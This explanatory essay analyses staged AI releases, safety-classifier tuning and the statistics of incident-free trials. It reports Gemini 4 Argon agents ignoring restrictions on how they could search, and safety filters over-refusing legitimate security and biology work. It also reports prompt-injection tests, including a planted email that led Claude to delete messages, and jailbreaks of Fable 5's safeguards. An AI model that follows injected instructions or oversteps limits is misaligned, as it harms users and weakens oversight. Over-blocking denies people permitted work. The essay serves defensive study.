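Anthropic started small mainly because attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email, a form of prompt injection. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* describes a test in which an email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them. Anthropic ran 123 such test cases covering 29 scenarios, with Claude acting without the user's approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time before Anthropic added protections and 11.2 percent afterwards. On a separate set of browser-specific attacks, the rate fell from 35.7 percent to zero.

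The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2 percent a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that releasing such a tool was a good idea at all. The risk is higher when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 11.2 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 70 percent of the time. That estimate is probably too high, since some attacks always fail and others nearly always work. The pilot's default settings also gave some protection, because users had to approve Claude's access to sites and were more involved than in the tests.

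In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and said that improved resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. On August 26, 2026, it announced general availability on every paid plan. By then, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026), Anthropic had trained its models on a library of attacks it had built from its own automated attacker, outside specialists and monitoring of real use. It had also added "probes", which scan what Claude reads and warn it about suspicious content. A new classifier compares each action with the user's original request before Claude carries it out.

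Anthropic eventually retired the test it had built for the pilot because the newest models had stopped failing it. Specialists then wrote stronger attacks for 129 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each scenario ten times per configuration.

| Test | Model and protections | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot test | Original pilot, before protections | 23.6% |
| Pilot test | Original pilot, with protections | 11.2% |
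| Pilot test | Claude Opus 4.5 with probes | 0% |
| New test | Claude Opus 4.5 with probes | 16.7% |
| New test | Claude Opus 5, no added protections | 3.8% |
| New test | Claude Fable 5 with probes and classifier | 0.3% |
| New test | Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5 with probes and classifier | 0% |

Opus 4.5 with probes was the strongest protection available in November 2025. It stopped every attack in the old test but let through one in six in the new one, so an attack success rate means little unless you know how skilled the attackers were. The latest figures may also overstate how well the newer models resist attack, because the specialists designed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and attacks aimed at the newer models might succeed more often. Still, the drop from 16.7 percent to almost zero on the same test is large.

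These figures come from deliberate tests, so they don't tell us how often the pilot's users came to harm. The tests also didn't cover some problems. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports a flaw that let an attacker take over the extension when a user merely visited a web page. The company Koi Security found the flaw, which has since been repaired. In 2026 researchers at LayerX found another weakness, involving other browser extensions. Shrivastava's *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* reports that the researchers still had concerns after Anthropic's repair. Both flaws were in the software around the model, and many subscribers could have used the extension happily for a long time without noticing either.

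The August 2026 release also let Claude approve its own actions if the classifier rated them safe. Users had previously approved them one by one. A developer that admits new users and removes a confirmation step at the same time will struggle to tell which change caused a rise in harm. It is better to try the new permission on existing users first. This may have partly happened, since Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs* reports that Max and Team subscribers got the updated extension some weeks before subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan.

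Anthropic still saw some risk in Claude in Chrome after making it generally available. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026), the company's safety guide still advised people to avoid sites with financial or medical information. It also recommended that businesses start with a short list of permitted sites and add to it gradually, which is a staged rollout within each business.

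### Gemini 4 Argon

Google gave its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a different kind of first group, vetted cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google withheld the model from the public on September 30, 2026, saying it wanted to avoid misuse by hackers. Google planned to gather the testers' feedback before a wide release, and it also gave the US government early access. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's safety documents, thezvi notes that Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached several of its danger thresholds.

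The experts got access through the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced the program four weeks earlier for governments and trusted partners. Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). The early testers soon found that software used by hospitals around the world had a flaw that exposed personal data.

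Thirteen days later Google opened Argon to paying developers and to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*, Google had promised this wider release "as soon as possible" in its September announcement and said who would get access first. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years, so little of it could have been completed in thirteen days. Defenders did have enough time to start finding and repairing flaws before the public had the model.

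The defenders' use was also a poor test of the public version. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, indicates that they worked without the usual guardrails. Their experience could show how good Argon was at finding software flaws, but not whether ordinary users could get around its refusals. Google had to rely on other tests for that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers resistance to jailbreaks and testing by outsiders. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of protection against jailbreaks at the wide release, and a prompt injection success rate of 0.7 percent in tests. October 13 was therefore largely the first stage of live use for the public safeguards, and it was a very large stage.

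Google then expanded Fairwind to hundreds more partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. Free users still had no access to Argon. In late October, the company Trajectory Labs gave 80 Argon agents an impossible task, and agents repeatedly ignored restrictions on how they could look for answers, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. Vetted experts might have seen this behavior during the first stage, but only if they had given the model similar tasks and watched closely.

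### Why early users are unrepresentative

Early users tend to be skilled and well behaved, either because the developer chose them or because they were keen enough to apply. Suppose experienced users of the assistant suffer a minor loss in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and beginners in 10 of every 100,000. If experienced users account for 90 percent of sessions in the trial, the average is 1.9 losses per 100,000 sessions. If they account for only 40 percent after full release, the average rises to 6.4. The developer can correct for this by measuring each group separately and weighting the results by each group's expected share of public use.

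No weighting helps with a group that is missing from the trial, and hostile users usually are. If *h* is the share of sessions by hostile users, *q* is the chance that such a session causes harm, and *p* is the chance for all other sessions, the overall harm rate is

(1 − h)p + hq.

If a trial includes only friendly users, *h* is zero and the trial measures only *p*, however long it lasts. Suppose *p* is one in ten million, *q* is 1 percent, and one session in 10,000 is hostile after full release. If the developer would expect 10 harms a week based on the trial's harm rate, there would actually be about 110.

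Attackers also have good reasons to wait. Suppose 1 percent of the assistant's users will visit a malicious web page that hijacks the assistant in 11.2 percent of visits. During the first stage, about 10 users would visit the page, and the attacker could expect about one success. After full release, 100,000 users would visit it, and the attacker could expect 11,200 successes. Even at a success rate of 0.3 percent, the page would hijack 300 assistants after full release, but probably none in the first stage. An early attack also gives the developer a chance to find and repair the weakness while little is at stake.

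Attacks can still happen during a vetted stage. Someone may steal an account, and a very capable model may be worth attacking right away. But if the developer sees no attacks, it can't tell whether the safeguards work or nobody has tried to get past them.

### Making the first stage less friendly

The most direct remedy is to pay attackers to take part. They should use the version meant for the public, with its safeguards in place, and have time to learn from failed attempts. If the monitoring team doesn't know which accounts belong to the attackers, the developer can also measure monitor recall. For example, if the attackers carry out 40 successful attacks and monitoring detects 30, recall for attacks of that kind is about 75 percent. Paid attackers help to estimate *q*, but not how many hostile users will come after release, which the developer has to estimate from other products.

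A developer can also admit people at random from a waiting list. This avoids favouring well-known partners or the earliest applicants, and it provides a comparison group, since those still waiting are similar to those admitted. The developer could ask both groups two months later whether they had lost money to fraud, which would reveal harms that never appear in the logs. But people who join a waiting list differ from those who don't, and a small lottery may miss attackers. If one applicant in 1,000 is hostile, a random group of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

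Finally, the developer can admit a small group of users without vetting, with low spending limits and staff who review most sessions. This can expose attackers while the damage they can do is small, although the most patient ones will still wait for a wider release. An unvetted group isn't suitable for a model that could help one person cause a catastrophe. In that case, the developer can first try the same safeguards on a weaker model.

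### The cost to people who have to wait

Solaiman counts reduced opportunities for groups that lack access to a system as a possible harm. Who has to wait often depends on price. The Chrome pilot required a plan costing at least $100 a month, and after the October release Argon cost at least $20 a month in Google's app, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Vetting can exclude people too. A small clinic benefits if a Fairwind partner finds a flaw in the clinic's software, but the clinic probably can't join the programme to check its own systems.

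Waiting also spares people the early failures, so the first users take on some risk for everyone else. But those who wait may still get a worse product. Solaiman warns that systems developed with fewer perspectives are more likely to work better for some groups than for others. If everyone in the pilot pays $100 a month and writes fluent English, the developer will tune the confirmation messages for people like them. Reserving some places in every stage for free users, chosen by lottery, would cost some revenue but would make access fairer and the evidence more representative.

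## Tuning a safeguard on live use: from Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

A developer can also release a system to everyone at once and restrict only the subjects it will help with. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, using classifiers to send requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict at first and loosened them over the following months.

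### What moving the threshold does

A classifier of this kind typically scores each request by how suspicious it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million sessions in a week of the computer-using assistant's third stage are hostile. Suppose too that the scores of harmless sessions form a bell curve around 0 and those of hostile sessions form one around 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.

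| Threshold | Hostile sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked | Extra harmless sessions blocked per extra hostile session stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 159 | 13,500 | – |
| 2.5 | 67 | 62,000 | 530 |
| 2.0 | 23 | 227,000 | 3,800 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 668,000 | 27,000 |

Each reduction in the classifier's threshold has a bigger downside than the one before. That downside is worth accepting to stop the last few hostile sessions if each could shut down a hospital's computers, but not if each would send a batch of spam. The developer can also set a lower threshold if a weaker model answers blocked requests, because a wrong block then harms users less than a refusal would.

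Before release, the developer has to guess both curves from requests that its own staff and testers wrote. Suppose one live session in 20 comes from people whose honest work looks odd, such as landlords sending bulk email, and these sessions score around 2. At a threshold of 2.5, the classifier would then block about 213,000 harmless sessions a week rather than 62,000. If attackers learn to word their requests to score around 3, it would miss 309 hostile sessions rather than 67.

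Live use reveals these two mistakes at different speeds. People complain within hours when a classifier blocks their work, and staff can read the blocked requests to see which were harmless. A missed attack looks like any other session until someone notices the damage, so a developer whose classifier is too lax may not find out for months. This is a good reason to start strict and loosen later, at least when missed misuse could do serious harm.

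### Trying the safeguards on a weaker model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 large partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) also set out a plan for wider release, in which the company would first add new safeguards to an upcoming model in its weaker Opus line and improve them there, where mistakes would do less damage. Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview, thought giving defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

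Claude Opus 4.7 followed on April 16. During training, Anthropic had experimented with ways to specifically hold back the model's hacking skills. It released the model with safeguards that blocked prohibited or high-risk security work. The company said that real use of these safeguards would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. Security professionals who needed the blocked functions could apply to a Cyber Verification Program.

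These first safeguards were fairly easy to get around. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes an automated attacker that tried to get each model to carry out short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with its successor Opus 4.8, and 5 percent with Fable 5. Part of the difference was probably deliberate, since Anthropic had less reason to be strict with a weaker model. Even so, the public trial on Opus 4.7 tested a much laxer filter than the one Anthropic later put on Fable 5.

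### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Glasswing partners got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

The filter for hacking works in two steps. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Whether the request is blocked depends on both results. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The filter also has what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", meaning that it blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic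 can adjust this margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. The safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough.

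Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Staff can use the records to look for attacks spread across many requests, which a classifier may miss if it is given only one conversation. They can also check which blocked requests were harmless.

The launch announcement mentions over 1,000 hours of outside testing that produced no *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that lets the user work as if the safeguards weren't there. Most of this testing wasn't on Fable. According to the system card, a public competition on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts. Only two jailbreaks succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable drew 2,000 attempts, none successful. Real attackers might fully automate their attacks, which participants couldn't do in either competition.

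The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress, finding a jailbreak that worked for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, so it was relying on monitoring to catch a determined attacker in time.

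### Complaints and a hidden safeguard

Complaints about false positives began at once. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Silicon Canals reported that Fable fell back to the weaker model when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that can cause brain disease). Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

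All this is compatible with a fallback rate below 5 percent, because that figure is an average over all users. If 4 percent of sessions concern security or biology and every one of them falls back, the average is still 4 percent. The figure also includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as a false-positive rate and reported significantly more blocks than that in tests with legitimate security work.

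Anthropic's standard test of harmless requests gave little warning of this. Fable refused 0.01 percent of sensitive but acceptable requests through the programming interface and 0.49 percent under Claude app conditions. The test counted refusals with fallback switched on, so it probably didn't count harmless questions that Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable.

A different kind of complaint concerned a hidden safeguard. Anthropic limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models, without telling users when this happened, because it didn't want other companies to use Fable to build powerful models that might lack adequate protections. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, it announced on June 10 that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. In an explanation reprinted by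 Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company called its choice to hide the safeguard the wrong trade-off and apologised.

The critics disagreed about what was wrong. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, thought Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters but objected to the hidden one. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company with the best model should stop using it to develop frontier AI, and that everyone else should have access to it.

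A hidden safeguard is also hard to tune. A researcher who doesn't know about it will blame the model for a poor answer instead of reporting a false positive, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that the safeguard is accurate. The visible version gives Anthropic better evidence, but the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Suspension and return

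On the afternoon of June 12, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

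The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The government cited national security without giving details, so most of what outsiders know about its reasoning comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop practically all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the reported results with other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested,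 including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show how far a more persistent attacker could have taken the same weakness. The UK institute had gone from single questions to several steps of an attack in only about two days, so the government had some reason to worry about what might follow. But the order also cut off most users, who were using Fable for things unrelated to security.

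Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the talks had made significant progress. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

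According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't say how many more, so it is hard to judge how much the fix disrupts harmless work. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have improved security less than it helped end the dispute.

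Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it added a lot to what existing tools can do, helped with many kinds of attack, was easy to turn into a real attack, or was easy for others to find. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two criteria.

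### Loosening the filters

On August 7, after about 40 days of public use in total, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. Its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules defining which content the classifier treats as safe, asked internal and outside experts for feedback, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. If the new classifier stops everything Anthropic wants to stop, at least 85 percent of the earlier biology fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary.

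Retraining a classifier with better rules and examples can make it block fewer harmless requests without missing more attacks, which moving the threshold can't do. A developer can also reduce the number of blocks by permitting something it used to forbid.

Fable 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1, had both more precise security safeguards and more lenient rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from these safeguards. Part of the reduction came from letting people use Fable to search for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them, so the 60 percent does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. The figure is relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which presumably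 included July's stricter classifier, so some of the improvement may just undo that change.

The Amazon report also mostly described Fable searching for flaws. Anthropic offered this ability to everyone less than three months after the suspension. That fits the company's view that the finding was minor, although defenders had also had the summer to fix their software.

Anthropic sets the filter according to what each model can do. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a weaker model released in the summer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic had kept security tasks out of Opus 5's training. Outside measurements of the filter also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test with harmless academic questions,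 warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

The September release also changed data retention. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls and runs automatic monitoring there. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any retention. This addresses their privacy concerns, but in the meantime Anthropic lacks the records it wanted for finding new attacks and false positives among these customers.

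Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the basic arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged security requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and 30-day retention is still the default. Exemptions have become more widely available. The Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access since October 6, and there is a similar programme for life scientists. If Fable keeps improving while the fallback models stay the same, users will lose more capability with each false positive, and Anthropic will have to keep reducing false positives to stop the overall burden from growing.

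### What Anthropic could learn from the weaker model

The public trial on Opus 4.7 could show what security professionals ask for in their ordinary work and which common tricks get past a classifier. The fall in the automated attacker's success rate from 73 to 5 percent suggests that Anthropic improved its safeguards a lot between April and June. But it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from live use, because Anthropic also made the filter stricter, trained it against automated attacks, and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

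Some problems could appear only on Fable. Its large safety margin was new, so nobody had yet complained about it, and its broad biology filter was also new. The hacking filter was partly different because Anthropic has to train a separate probe to read each model's internal activity.

Fable was also a more attractive target. Someone who got past the filter on Opus 4.7 gained access to a model that was much worse at hacking, so the best attackers had little reason to reveal their methods there. The government stopped Fable even though Anthropic's automated attacker completed very few of its tasks on Fable and most of them on Opus 4.7. This makes sense if a bypass could expose far more dangerous abilities, but a trial on Opus 4.7 couldn't show how the government would react to a bypass of Fable.

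Anthropic could have learned more from Opus by running a version of the stricter filter in the background and recording what it would have blocked, including how often it was triggered by requests for secure code, before anyone lost access. A short first stage on Fable would also have helped. If 10,000 randomly chosen people had each used it for ten sessions in a week, a fallback rate just under 5 percent would have produced nearly 5,000 examples. Anthropic probably learned little more about common false positives from the immediate wide release than it would have from this stage. The main advantage of the wide release was that most people could use the model straight away.

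### Whether the first setting was too strict or too loose

In biology, the first setting was far too strict by Anthropic's own later standard. The company didn't need live traffic to discover this, since it could test the filter on harmless questions from a school textbook. It accepted the problem because waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This was a good trade-off for most people, since fewer than one session in 20 fell back on average, and a capable model usually still answered. It was worse for professional biologists, who in late 2026 still need special permission to use the model's strongest abilities in their field.

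In security, the first setting was too strict for some requests and arguably too loose for others. The filter blocked a request to read a blog post but let through the requests in the Amazon report. No threshold can correct both errors if the classifier rates some harmless requests as more suspicious than some it is meant to stop. When Anthropic corrected one error in July, it made the other worse.

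Whether the filter was too loose depends on its purpose. Anthropic wanted to block cyberattack help that people couldn't get from other models, and by that standard the bypass reached only the safety margin. The government seems to have thought that a bypass was serious enough to justify suspending the model, even if the results so far were modest. A private agreement on severity before the launch might have avoided the suspension, but there was no common scale to base it on at that point.

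Anthropic's figures for the later changes mostly cover false positives. Its evidence about missed misuse comes mainly from tests, including outside tests of Fable 5.1 that found no jailbreak of critical severity. There is therefore good reason to believe that the filters block legitimate use less often, but it is less certain that the changes haven't helped attackers. Anthropic could check for missed misuse by having staff read a random sample of the security-related sessions that the classifiers let through, where it still has the records.

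## What a trial period without incidents proves

A developer who finds no misuse in a random sample of sessions still has to work out how much misuse the sample could have missed. The same problem comes up every time a developer decides whether to move to the next stage after one without incidents.

### The rule of three

Suppose each session causes harm with probability *p* and sessions do not affect one another. The chance that *n* sessions pass without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small *p* is about exp(−pn). The developer can then ask how high the harm rate would have to be to make a clean period unlikely, say with a chance of only 5 percent. Setting exp(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

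p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is 3/n, and the 99 percent upper bound is 4.6/n. The table applies the rule to one week without incidents for the computer-using assistant.

| Stage | Clean sessions | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harms a week at full release, at that bound | Chance of a clean week if the true rate is one in a million |
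|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 6 in a million | 600 | 61% |
| 3 | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 30 | 0.005% |

A first week without incidents is therefore compatible with 30,000 harms a week at full release, though this isn't a forecast and the true number may well be zero. Confusion between possible and expected rates also occurs in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on the market. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

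A clean first week still helps rule out frequent faults. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the assistant causes harm in one session in 10,000 or in one in a million. One clean week with 1,000 users lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 27 percent, and five clean weeks lower it to under 1 percent. But even five clean weeks barely help distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in ten million, because at either rate five weeks would nearly always pass without harm.

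The bound rises less than people might expect after a harm occurs. It is 4.7/n with one detected harm, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. Three users lost their bank's emails in the first 20,000 sessions. At that rate, full release would lead to about 15,000 such losses a week, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 4,000 to 39,000.

The rule also applies to subsets of the traffic. If one session in 50 involves a bank account, the first week contains only 200 such sessions. The upper bound on their incident rate is 3/200, or 1.5 percent, which few people would accept for a system that can move their money.

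### Harms that monitoring misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were when a study has found no side effects, as well as how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

If monitor recall is *r*, a session leads to a *detected* harm with probability rp. A clean period therefore limits rp to 3/n, and the bound on the harm rate itself is

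p ≈ 3/(rn).

If monitoring detects 20 percent of harms, every bound in the table is five times as high. The assistant could then cause up to 150,000 harms a week at full release after a clean first stage, 3,000 after a clean second stage and 150 after a clean third.

The developer usually knows *r* only roughly. If the estimate of 75 percent comes from only 40 attacks by paid testers, the true figure could easily be as low as 62 percent. It may be much lower for harms that don't resemble the testers' attacks. Monitoring during a two-week stage has a recall of zero for fraud committed with a leaked medical record six months later, so no number of clean sessions in that stage can put an upper bound on how often such fraud happens.

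### Sessions that resemble one another

The 10,000 sessions come from only 1,000 people, and the same person tends to visit the same websites and ask for the same things, so the sessions aren't the independent observations that the rule of three assumes. In the extreme case, a confusing button on one bank's website harms certain customers every time they use the assistant, and everybody else is safe. The first stage then provides only 1,000 observations. Up to 3 people in 1,000 could be affected, which is 30,000 of the eventual 10 million users. At ten sessions each per week, they could suffer 300,000 harms a week.

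Most harms fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A common rough correction divides the number of sessions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of sessions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' sessions) to 1 (all the same). The table uses ρ = 0.1.

| Trial | Sessions | Independent sessions it is worth |
|---|---|---|
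| 1,000 people for 1 week | 10,000 | 5,300 |
| 1,000 people for 10 weeks | 100,000 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 people for 50 weeks | 500,000 | 9,800 |
| 50,000 people for 1 week | 500,000 | 263,000 |

Observing 1,000 people for fifty weeks is as informative as observing 50,000 people for one week only if sessions are independent. If each person's sessions are even modestly similar to one another, the same 1,000 people can never provide more information than 10,000 independent sessions would, so the developer should admit new people or replace some of the old ones. Keeping some users for a long time still helps detect harms that develop slowly.

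Sessions in the same week also resemble one another. For example, a week without incidents in August is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle tax returns in April.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose the assistant causes harm in one session in a million, and its monitor detects every harm but also flags one harmless session in 1,000. In a million sessions, the monitor would flag one harmful session and about 1,000 harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise 10 false alarms a week in the first stage, 10,000 in the third and 100,000 at full release.

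Somebody has to check them. If staff can check 2,000 flagged sessions a week, chosen at random, they get through a fifth of the flags in the third stage and a fiftieth at full release. The effective recall of the whole process falls to 20 percent and then to 2 percent, even though the monitor itself misses nothing. With *f* for the false-positive rate and *R* for the number of flags that staff can check, the effective recall is about R/(fn), and the upper bound after a clean week becomes

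3/(rn) = 3f/R.

Once staff have more flags than they can check, the bound no longer depends on the number of sessions, so adding users doesn't improve the evidence. In the example, the bound stays at 1.5 in a million, or 150 harms a week at full release, whether the assistant has 1 million users or 10 million. To improve it, the developer needs more staff, a monitor with fewer false positives, or a way to have staff check the most serious cases first.

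Real monitors can be much worse than the one in this example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One of them rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one about 88 percent of the time. But when set to catch 80 percent of attacks, it raises 12 false alarms per real attack if 2 percent of sessions are attacks, and about 250 if 0.1 percent are. If one session in a million were an attack, it would raise roughly 250,000 false alarms per real attack.

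The share of false alarms also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. At a 2 percent attack rate, 11.7 percent of this detector's alarms are real if all the other sessions are ordinary, but only 3.9 percent if they are all hard cases for the detector. Another detector ranks sessions better but catches only 68 percent of attacks in the final test, although it was set to catch 80 percent. A developer who used 80 percent instead of 68 percent in the formula 3/(rn) would get a bound that is too low.

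### Looking at the data every day

Developers watch the data during a stage so they can withdraw a harmful version quickly. But an ordinary statistical test has its stated error rate only if they run it once. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, running it ten times as the data accumulate raises that chance to about 19 percent, because a random fluctuation could cross the test's threshold on any of the ten runs.

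The opposite mistake matters more when deciding whether to expand. Suppose the assistant causes harm in 6 sessions in a million, an average of three harms a week in the second stage. Each week then has a 5 percent chance of passing without harm. If the developer waits for a clean week and then expands, it has a 40 percent chance of expanding within ten weeks, and the full release would cause an average of 600 harms a week. The last week before expansion looks like the clean week in the first table, but the rule of three doesn't apply to a week that the developer picked because it was clean. The developer has to count all the sessions and harms since the last change that could plausibly have reduced the harm rate.

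*Sequential tests* allow people to look as often as they like. One simple version divides a fixed error budget among the looks, for example 2.5 percent for the first look, 1.25 percent for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 percent. Another, based on work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, suits rare harms well. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a harm rate of p₀ or more. After *n* sessions with *k* harms, it calculates how much better a rate ten times lower would explain the data:

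L = 0.1ᵏ · exp(0.9 · p₀n).

If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the chance that L *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the developer checks. L reaches 20 when

n ≥ (3.33 + 2.56k)/p₀.

To rule out a rate of 6 harms per million sessions, the assistant needs about 555,000 clean sessions, which takes about eight days with 50,000 users. The rule of three would require seven days, so being able to check the results every day adds roughly one day. Each detected harm lengthens the stage by about six days but doesn't force the developer to start again. Like the rule of three, this test needs correcting for recall and for similarity between sessions.

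Netflix uses sequential tests when it tries out new software on a small, randomly chosen group of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the company's engineers kept rerunning tests designed for a single use. To show the effect, Lindon et al. ran 100 simulations in which the old and new versions were identical and tested for a difference after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised a false alarm in 64 and 57 of the simulations, while the sequential test raised none.

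The sequential test estimates a range for the whole distribution of a measurement, such as the delay before a film starts, and makes that range wide enough to hold at every moment of the trial. With 1,000 observations, the range is about twice as wide as it would be for a single look at the data, so small differences take longer to find. Large differences still show up quickly. In two real trials, the test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in delays and 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped films from playing. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

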